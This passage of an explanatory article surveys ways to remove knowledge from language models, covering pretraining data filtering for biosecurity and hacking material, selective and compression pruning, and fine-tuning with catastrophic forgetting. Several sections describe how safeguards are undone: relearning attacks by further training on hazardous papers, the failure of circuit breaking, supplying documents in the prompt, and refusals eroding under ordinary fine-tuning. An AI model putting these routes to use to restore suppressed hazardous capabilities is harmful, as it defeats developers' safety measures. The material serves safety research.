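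The researchers targeted harmless facts related to weapons knowledge rather than real weapons knowledge. A public test, WMDP-Bio, covers these facts in 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The test's makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, and the researchers used these papers as examples of what to remove.

### How the filter works

The filter's first stage is a keyword search. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model read 15,231 of the papers and pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their biology papers were in the hazardous ones. This left 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". Any document with two or more of these terms counts as suspect. The search takes little compute, and it cleared 91.58%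 of the documents in the main training data.

A keyword search also catches a lot of harmless text. On a labeled test set that included web pages, it flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The second stage is therefore a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labeled documents to recognize hazardous content from its meaning. Most of their expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, so they had another language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and news-style articles. The classifier scores each piece of a flagged document between 0 and 1, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above 0.0105.

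O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the keyword search and removes every document it flags. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main training data and 9.36% from the final phase, the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more science and instructions. The weak filter treats the main data the same way but adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

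Both versions remove far more than the hazardous text. When the researchers raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the main data. So the classifier rated nearly 90% of what the keyword search removed from that data as more likely harmless than hazardous.

Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the computation for training one model. About 70% of this went into preparing the classifier, which a developer does only once. Relative to training, the filter would take much less computation for a large model, about 0.006% for Llama 3.1 405B, because the computation needed to filter a text does not depend on how many weights the model has.

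The GPU time for filtering was less negligible, at about 2,900 GPU-hours (80 GPUs for a day and a half), compared with 15,600 for training a model. The filtering GPUs were presumably running well below full speed.

### What the filtered models knew

A model can score above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly when given only the answer options. They also ran a version in which the model is never shown the options together. Its choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length.

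| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

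The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when each answer was scored separately, but they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown together. Some of that remaining lead may be real knowledge, and some may be skill at ruling out unlikely options. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions from other subjects raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so the filtered models' lower scores were not simply due to unfamiliarity with the format.

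The general scores hardly changed, except for a seven-point gain on LAMBADA. That gain is probably mostly noise, since another measurement in the same paper put the unfiltered model at 51.87%. All of these models are weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered just over half of the full WMDP-Bio test correctly, so the experiment cannot show what a much more capable model would work out for itself.

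### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. A relearning test imitates this by training a model on related data to see how fast removed knowledge returns. O'Brien and colleagues ran an unusually long test, training for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the hazardous papers.

The comparison model was the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards that developers can add after training. Circuit breaking trains small adapters that change the model's internal activations on hazardous text but preserve them on harmless text. Before any further training, it suppressed hazardous answers about as well as filtering did.

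The filtered models and the models with safeguards added after training differed once the researchers trained them further. The filtered models resisted relearning the hazardous knowledge for all 10,000 steps, which O'Brien and colleagues put at more than ten times what the safeguards could withstand. Earlier studies had typically undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. This makes sense if circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge still in the weights, because further training then only has to undo the suppression, whereas a filtered model has to learn the facts for the first time.

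Ten thousand steps is a small obstacle in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which costs perhaps $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, because producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But the papers in those datasets came from PubMed, a public database, so much of that money presumably paid for expert work that an attacker might partly skip.

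A filtered model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. The researchers had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers. The filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt contained the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with both protections did best overall, but none withstood an attacker who first trained them on the papers and then put the abstract in the prompt.

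How much this matters depends on who has the documents. Someone who can find the right paper and paste it into a prompt could also read it, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little then. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could filter its model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

The researchers also tried teaching a filtered model false biology instead of only leaving it ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts, then mixed the rewritten papers into the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered model's score on the hazardous questions. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the model guess the answers.

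### Smaller and larger effects

Few groups can afford to train a model twice to measure a filter's effect. The training runs for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000 in total. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the large AI companies have the money for such work but reveal little about their training data. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data for its open-weight model.

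In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The filtered model did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, ordinary prose or computer code. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the hazardous knowledge back.

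Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to judge a filter before training a model on its output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, was the best of their six kinds of classifier at sorting artificial test documents. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained without any filter. They suggest that this happened because the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

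Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trying to preserve knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than removing documents did. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

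In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models trained on token-filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered data. This is evidence against the objection that a filtered model may know too little about a danger to refuse to help with it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. The company had noticed that the model got better at breaking into software as training continued. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced this to computer security material in the mid-training data, which is used after the bulk of pre-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

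The effect of the removal was measured on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore canceled about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

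K3.1 Pro does not show what retraining from scratch would achieve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had. But that knowledge explains only part of the result, because the score rose by almost 48 points during training from which Moonshot had removed the security material. Unless Moonshot missed a great deal of that material, most of the rise must have come from training on other material, probably general coding.

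Moonshot said it aimed not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. It succeeded on its own test, since an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%. In a later, less reassuring test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had K3.1 Pro attack three simulated computer networks and found it about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level.

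### Why a capability can survive without its texts

A model trained from scratch on filtered data can still produce a removed answer if it can work it out from what it has learned. If a developer deletes every page that states 37 × 43 = 1,591, a model that has learned to multiply will still give the right answer. But if the developer deletes every page with the winning numbers of a certain lottery draw, the model can't work them out.

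Many WMDP-Bio questions ask what researchers observed in particular experiments, which is hard for a model to infer if those results are filtered out of its training data. Hacking depends more on general skills. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code and work out what the program will do with unexpected input, which programmers also do when they fix ordinary bugs. A developer who filtered out everything that teaches these skills would not get a useful coding model.

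After safety training, models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text have sometimes been easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no precise knowledge.

Filters also miss some hazardous documents. If a keyword search catches 98% of them and its misses are independent, a fact that appears in 35 documents has about an even chance of getting through at least once. One mention may not be enough for a model to learn the fact, but models can sometimes learn a lot from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

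Lizzo and Heck's claim is therefore right about data that the developer has identified, but not about capabilities. Even if a filter removed every text on a subject, the model could still work the subject out from the remaining data, so the developer has to test the finished model to find out whether it can.

Researchers disagree about whether filtering will keep working as models improve. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective with size, as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened. But O'Brien has since written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable. Both may be right, because larger filtered models in Rathi and Radford's experiments still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, even as they fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts. A more capable model should also get more out of a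 document in its prompt. If the concern is whether a model can help someone do harm, its absolute ability matters more than how far it trails an unreleased, unfiltered model.

Filtering also gives every user the same model. A vaccine laboratory may need virology knowledge that a public chatbot should lack, so a developer who relies on filtering would have to train two models to serve both. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason and proposes GRAM, which trains one model with removable parts. But GRAM may not help with skills like hacking either, since Anthropic warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

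## Pruning for compression and pruning to remove a skill

Retraining and filtering both produce a new model, while pruning sets some of the weights in a finished model to zero. Engineers mostly prune to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, and Lizzo and Heck have that use in mind when they write that pruning does not target knowledge. But a developer can also use pruning to remove a skill, depending on the rule for choosing the weights.

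### How compression picks its weights

Magnitude pruning, the simplest and most widely used rule, removes the weights closest to zero. The developer picks a sparsity, which is the share of weights to remove, and gives each weight the score

|W_ij|,

where W_ij connects input j of a layer to its output i. The lowest-scoring weights go, up to the chosen sparsity.

A small weight can still matter if it multiplies a large number. Wanda, a method from 2023, takes this into account with the score

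|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖.

Here ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j over a sample of text, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For each output, Wanda removes the lowest-scoring share of the weights that lead to it. A weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 50 scores 5, and a weight of 0.8 on an input with norm 2 scores 1.6. Of these two, magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 0.1 first, while Wanda would remove the weight of 0.8 first.

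*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested both rules on three small models. Removing half the weights of Llama 3.2 1B raised its perplexity from 17.7 to 53.1 with Wanda and to 2,583 with magnitude pruning. The paper concludes that Wanda is consistently better, but its figures for Gemma 3 1B contradict this at lower sparsities. With 20% of that model's weights removed, its perplexity was 94 after magnitude pruning and 286 after Wanda.

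Neither formula contains a forget set. The earlier example model has weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 and was trained on the retain input (1, 0) and the forget input (1, 1). Over both inputs, the norms of the two input features are √2 and 1, so Wanda scores the weights 1.41 and 2. Like magnitude pruning, it removes w₁, which is the wrong weight.

A developer can indirectly influence which weights Wanda removes by choosing the sample text. If the sample contains only the retain input, the norms are 1 and 0, the scores are also 1 and 0, and Wanda removes w₂, which produces exactly the retrained model. In a real language model this method would be imprecise, because Wanda would also tend to remove weights that serve any other text missing from the sample. Engineers who want to compress a model normally use general text. Borobia and colleagues, for example, used 300,000 tokens of educational web pages.

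### What compression does to knowledge

Compression removes knowledge earlier than overall test scores suggest. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned models with 13 to 33 billion weights and compared how well they recalled facts from training with how well they used information in the prompt. They mainly used SparseGPT, which removes weights and then adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy across four models stayed within 5% of its original value.

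| Task | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no evidence in the prompt | 30% |
| Web search questions, no evidence in the prompt | 40% |
| Trivia questions, evidence in the prompt | 50% |
| Google search questions, evidence in the prompt | 60% |
| Questions where the prompt contradicts the true answer | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from 32 examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from 32 examples in the prompt | 70% |

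Smaller models that had never been pruned showed the same pattern. Replacing a 30-billion-weight OPT model with the 13-billion version lowered accuracy by more than 5% on questions without evidence, but with evidence in the prompt even the 6.7-billion version was accurate enough. Models therefore seem to recall fewer facts because they have less capacity, whichever weights are missing. Jin and colleagues conjecture that storing more facts takes more weights, while learning from a prompt needs only a small, general mechanism. A model that has lost a fact through pruning can still use it when a user supplies it, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could.

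The amount of knowledge lost at a given sparsity varies widely with the pruning method. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of pruning Qwen3-8B to about 43% sparsity. After 4:8 pruning, which removes four weights from every group of eight, the model got 1.33% of the questions right on FreebaseQA, a test of factual recall. It got 25.16% right when an AI agent guided the pruning instead. *DART-ing Through the Drift* (2026) reports that removing 70% of the feed-forward network hurt performance on specialized tests, such as medical exam questions, more than on general ones, and that small models lost more than large ones.

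*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) examines which facts models lose first, using seven ways of damaging networks of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Pruning and quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, both removed rare answers first and left common knowledge in place. For short answers, what a model lost first depended on what it had learned before the damage. Overall test scores understate the loss because they mostly measure common knowledge, and the damaged models gave little sign that anything was missing.

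Borobia and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of the original model's features had a close match in the pruned model, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. But the order in which answers fail is better evidence about knowledge, because a match only means that the two models have features pointing in a similar direction. The pruned model may still fail to turn that feature into the right word, and Borobia and colleagues found that the surviving features had no more effect on the output than the others.

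Compression also makes models worse at reproducing their training data. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) examines the pruning of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in a text to another. As the researchers pruned more heads, the model could reproduce fewer training passages word for word, regardless of which benchmark they had used to choose the heads. Removing the same number of heads at random severely damaged the model's general language ability.

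Compression has a fair chance of destroying a private address, because an address is a rare answer. But a developer cannot target the address alone, and would also lose an unknown number of other rare answers, perhaps including how to recognize an uncommon disease. Dangerous knowledge that appears in many documents would probably survive compression.

### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, put the forget set into the formula. Their method, selective pruning, deletes neurons that matter much for the forget set and little for the retain set. The score of a neuron n is

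Score(n) = Importance(forget set, n) / (Importance(retain set, n) + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In most of their experiments, the importance of a neuron for a dataset is its average absolute activation there. They chose this because most neurons are close to zero on most inputs, so a neuron that is far from zero on computer code is presumably contributing something to the model's handling of code.

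A neuron with an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.1 on ordinary text scores about 6. One that averages 2.0 on both scores about 1, and it stays, although it is more active on code than the other neuron. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model on samples of forget and retain text, about 100,000 tokens each, and record the activations.
2. Score every feed-forward neuron and delete the top 2% by setting all the weights into and out of them to zero.
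3. Record the activations of the pruned model and repeat.

Recording the activations again helps because another part of a network sometimes takes over the work of a deleted part. A developer would stop once the model had lost enough of the unwanted skill or too much of its other skills. Pochinkov and Schoots ran all 50 rounds, until no feed-forward neurons were left, and measured accuracy along the way.

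The method needs little computation because it never calculates a gradient. For a model with 6.7 billion weights, scoring the neurons in all 50 rounds takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than half as many as Yao and colleagues' gradient ascent run on Yi-6B. Pochinkov and Schoots ran every experiment on a single consumer graphics card.

They tested four families of language models: OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa. The largest model had almost seven billion weights. In one set of experiments, they removed the ability to handle code and tried to keep the ability to handle general text, or the reverse. In another, they tried to separate Python from other programming languages. They also removed the ability to recognize birds from image classifiers.

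Every model lost more accuracy on the forget set than on the retain set. When pruning reduced the largest OPT model's next-token accuracy on code by about 80%, its accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. With less pruning, accuracy fell by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. These percentages are relative to the model's accuracy before pruning. The 1.3-billion-weight OPT model predicts about 70% of tokens correctly in code and 51% in general text. If the largest model started from the same figures, the heavier pruning would leave it with about 14% on code and 41% on general text.

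This is selective, but it also does a lot of damage to other abilities. When OPT's perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, its perplexity on general text had doubled. For comparison, Wanda multiplied the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B by 1.2 at 30% sparsity and by 3 at 50%. Jin and colleagues found that models start to lose facts in about that range, so the pruned OPT model had probably lost many facts unrelated to code. Perplexity would not reveal this loss because it is averaged over all tokens.

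Separating Python from other code was harder than separating code from general text, as expected for skills that overlap so much. The results also depended on the model. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned feed-forward neurons in OPT-1.3B, accuracy fell by up to 59.6 percentage points more on code than on general text. When they pruned units in the attention layers, the gap reached only 28.4 points. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 46 points for both kinds of pruning. They suspect that the results differ between models because OPT was trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons at each training step, and Pythia was not. They had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, because it should encourage a network to keep spare copies of them. Their explanation for the difference is only a guess, because the models also differ in other ways.

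Removing a narrower behavior did less damage to the model's other abilities. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large to make it less abusive. The share of toxic comments it wrote fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2 7B, deleting 0.5% of the neurons in one round cut the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, from 33.6% to 33.0%. But after a second round of the same size, the MMLU score dropped to zero and the model produced garbled text. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second round removed a few neurons with very large activations that the rest of the network depended on. A ratio of averages can't show this in advance, so a developer has to test the model after every round.

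They compared selective pruning with a retrained model only in an experiment on images, where the aim was to make a classifier with 100 classes forget rockets.

| Model | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| Retrained without rockets | 90.1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 85.5% | 60.1% |
| Selectively pruned | 89.4% | 0% |

Here pruning came close to retraining, and it beat plain fine-tuning on both measures. It was almost as good with mushrooms, where the pruned model still recognized 3% of the pictures and the retrained model recognized none. A class of pictures has its own label and shares little with most of the others, so it is probably easier to remove than a skill like programming.

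Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, argue that pruning neurons harms a model's overall abilities because neurons have several functions. They show two neurons in the small model Gemma 2B that respond strongly to programming keywords and symbols but also respond to numbers, so deleting them to remove coding could damage arithmetic. Two neurons are weak evidence about a whole network, but the damage to OPT's performance on general text is consistent with the argument.

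Their alternative does not change the weights. They record a layer's activations while the model works on forget questions, and draw a box around these activations, centered on their average. If the activations for a new question fall inside the box, the model stops and returns a message that the query is not valid. On Llama 3 8B, a box of the right size contained the activations for all the mathematics questions and none of the coding questions. Accuracy on the unwanted skill fell by more than 80%, and other abilities usually fell by less than 10%. This method suppresses the skill but does not remove it, and anyone who has the weights can delete the check. But the result suggests that two skills can use many of the same neurons and still produce patterns of activity that are easy to tell apart. Selective pruning cannot use these patterns because it scores each neuron separately.

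### How many neurons hold a fact

Selective pruning works to the extent that the unwanted knowledge is in neurons that the rest of the model seldom uses. The two-weight model shows this if each component of an input is treated as the activation of one neuron. With the retain input (1, 0) and the forget input (1, 1), the first neuron scores about 1 and the second scores 1/ε, which is very large. Selective pruning deletes the second neuron, which gives the retrained model. But if the retain input is (1, −1), both neurons have an average absolute activation of 1 on both sets. Their scores are equal, and deleting either one makes the model answer the retain input incorrectly.

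The evidence on whether pruning can remove single facts is mixed. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes a search for neurons that respond consistently to one person or thing, however the prompt mentions it. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off one such neuron made the model unable to recall facts about the matching entity but left its knowledge of other entities intact. The evidence was weaker in some other model families.

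In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, a single fact usually depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that the model recalls facts through several paths, so blocking one may leave others open. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) points out that language models often store more facts than they have neurons, so some neurons must serve several facts.

These findings may be compatible. The neurons tied to one entity were mostly in early layers, where they may help the model identify the subject of the text, while neurons in later layers supply the facts. For most entities, switching on a single one of these early neurons was enough for the model to recall correct facts about the entity, even when the prompt did not mention it. This suggests that the facts are stored elsewhere and that the neuron only gives the model access to them. Deleting the neuron would then only suppress the knowledge, because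 the later layers would still hold it.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs at a time. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at every step, its training loss rose by only 2.9%. The strongest neurons differ from one token to the next, so this does not show that a developer could delete 92% of them. The result supports selective pruning only if code and ordinary text rely on different neurons.

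The search may be harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. For each token, the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about 20 times as many neurons. A fact may therefore involve more neurons in a large model.

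A developer also has to find the right neurons, and the scores used to find them can be misleading. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines a common method that estimates how much each neuron contributed to a correct answer. For each of 20 factual prompts, an average of 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons came from the same group of 27. These neurons route information in general rather than store particular facts. Switching such neurons off improved the model's recall of facts by 8 percentage points, so deleting them to remove a fact might make the model better at recalling it.

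Selective pruning could avoid some of this error, because a neuron that is equally active on both datasets gets a score near 1. But the score measures only how active a neuron is, not what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap's neuron, for example, pushes the output towards "John", but an automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name. Because a neuron's contribution to the output can be read, a developer could check each candidate before deleting it, although this would take far more work than computing a ratio.

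### Whether pruned knowledge comes back

Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that pruning is more likely to eradicate a behavior than other methods, which may only hide it. Their main experiments do not show this. They could have checked with a relearning test but did not run one, saying that retraining language models is expensive. This is a weak reason, since a relearning test can be quite short.

Ordinary further training never restores the neurons that selective pruning deletes. The method sets the weights into and out of a feed-forward neuron to zero, along with its bias, a constant added to its input. The neuron's activation is then always zero, so the gradient for its outgoing weights is zero. The gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, because the neuron has no effect on the output. A lost skill can therefore return only through other neurons.

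Other neurons seem able to take over the function of pruned ones. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned neurons that represented a chosen concept and then retrained the models, which quickly regained their performance. Some of the concept moved to earlier layers, and some moved to neurons that already represented similar concepts. A network that spreads its knowledge across many neurons may keep enough related material to rebuild what is missing. The result doesn't show whether the facts survived the pruning or the models learned them again from the retraining data. Finding out would require comparing how quickly the pruned model relearns the facts with how quickly a model that had never seen the data learns them.

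### Pruning as preparation for unlearning

Pruning for compression can also help with unlearning, even though it doesn't target particular knowledge. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) pruned image classifiers before applying existing approximate unlearning methods. The resulting models were closer to retrained models than when the same methods were applied to the full networks.

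The two-weight model suggests one reason. Many pairs of weights fit the retain input (1, 0), but once pruning fixes w₂ at zero, the only solution is w₁ = 1. Real pruned networks still have many solutions, but pruning leaves fewer directions in which an unlearning method can go wrong.

It is unclear how well this would carry over to language models. A language model has to store an enormous number of facts, whereas an image classifier needs to know only what its classes look like. Jin and colleagues found that recall of facts worsened once sparsity passed 30%. Pruning a language model heavily to make unlearning more accurate could therefore remove more knowledge than the unlearning itself.

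Lizzo and Heck's claim is therefore right about pruning for compression, since the scores that magnitude pruning and Wanda assign don't indicate which knowledge to remove. But it is wrong about pruning in general, because selective pruning targets a body of knowledge. In the largest OPT model, selective pruning cut accuracy on code about four times as much as accuracy on general text. A developer who wants to remove a broad skill and can accept some general damage has reason to try it, particularly as a trial takes little compute. There is much less reason to use it on a single fact.

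## Fine-tuning and the loss of unrelated abilities

Fine-tuning, unlike pruning, deletes none of the model's weights. A developer can use it to remove knowledge by training the model to refuse questions about a subject, training it to give different answers, or training it only on material it should keep. Lizzo and Heck object that fine-tuning often damages abilities unrelated to its purpose.

### Refusals, replacement answers and retained text

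In each case the developer tries to make the same quantity small,

L(θ) = −(average of log p_θ(next token | the text before it)),

and only the training text differs.

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on questions about the unwanted subject, each paired with a reply such as "I can't help with that." The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the opening words of a refusal, and it does not depend on what the model would write if its reply began differently. Training can therefore reach a low loss while leaving the weights that supply the answer almost unchanged.

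Refusals are also easy to undo by accident. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, took small models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 88% of harmful requests before training on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, and 75.5% afterwards. On a separate set of forbidden requests, the rated harmfulness of its answers almost tripled. The puzzles teach nothing about dangerous subjects, so any dangerous knowledge in those answers must already have been in the model's weights. The effect varies, however. In Qwen3.5-4B, the same puzzles lowered the refusal rate from 96% to 81% without making the answers more harmful, while training on a question-answering dataset raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 2.8% to 15.6%. These results fit the view that refusal training only suppresses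 knowledge, though Abro and Tahir did not set out to test removal.

Training on replacement answers suppresses the old answer more directly. Probabilities add up to one, so a model that gives a new address 95% of the probability has at most 5% left for the old one. But this holds only for the wordings in the training text, and another phrasing may still produce the old address. The developer also has to choose the replacement. In the two-weight model, fine-tuning matched retraining only when the new answer happened to be the one a retrained model would give.

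If the developer trains only on retained text, nothing in the loss penalizes the old knowledge. This is why the forget answers survived in Ding and colleagues' linear models, and why Pochinkov and Schoots' fine-tuned image classifier still recognized most rockets. To remove more, the developer can train for longer or raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The weights then move further, and the model gets worse at anything the retained text does not cover. This method can therefore remove knowledge only through the side effect Lizzo and Heck warn about.

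### Why new training harms old abilities

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. After one round of the new sums, the network could no longer do the old ones properly. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen concluded that the harm was catastrophic when a network learned one thing after another, but not when it learned both together.

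A short calculation explains the harm. Let L_old be the model's loss on its old tasks, θ₀ its weights before fine-tuning and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For small changes,

L_old(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ L_old(θ₀) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

Here g is the slope of the old loss at θ₀, and the matrix H is its curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes as the weights move. A model that has finished training on its old tasks sits near a low point of their loss, where the slope is about zero. The middle term then disappears, and the harm is about

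½ ΔᵀHΔ, or ½ Σ hᵢΔᵢ² if each weight acts separately,

where hᵢ is the curvature for weight i. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) builds its account of forgetting on this approximation.

In the two-weight model, the squared error on the retain input (1, 0) is (w₁ − 1)², whose curvature is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Fine-tuning the forget answer to 0 lowered both weights by 1.5, so the formula gives a harm of ½ × 2 × 1.5² = 2.25. This exactly matches the actual squared error, since the retain answer fell from 1 to −0.5. All of the harm came from w₁, because changing w₂ by any amount would have left the retain answer the same. Fine-tuning still lowered both weights equally because its loss does not include this curvature.

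Because the change is squared, moving the weights twice as far does about four times the harm. Curvature matters just as much. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that networks forget less if they start from pretrained weights than from random ones, because pretraining tends to lead to flatter low points. However, the formula fails for large changes, and a language model is not at a low point for every task it can do. Where the slope is not zero, a change in the weights can also improve the model at an old task.

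The formula suggests a remedy, which is to make changes expensive where the curvature is high. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, did this with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)².

Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i, an estimate of curvature that is easy to compute even for large networks. λ sets how much the old tasks count. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it pulls harder on the weights that matter more to the old tasks.

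With F = (2, 0) in the two-weight model, fine-tuning the forget answer to 0 ends at the weights (1, −1), a result that earlier required the retain example itself. A penalty of (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 2)², which treats both weights alike, ends at (0, 1). The retain answer is then 0 when it should be 1, and the forget answer is 1, not the 0 the developer wanted.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, then trained it on a different shuffling. With ordinary training, the network lost the old task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally mostly preserved the old task but prevented the network from learning the new one properly. The network could do both with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes more heavily for weights that matter more to the old task. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each from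 0 for random play to 1 for human level. With ordinary training, the total score stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game, whereas it learned several with elastic weight consolidation.

A developer who uses this penalty for removal has to estimate F on the retain set alone. The old data also includes the forget set, so estimating F on all of it would protect the unwanted knowledge too.

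### Counting lost answers

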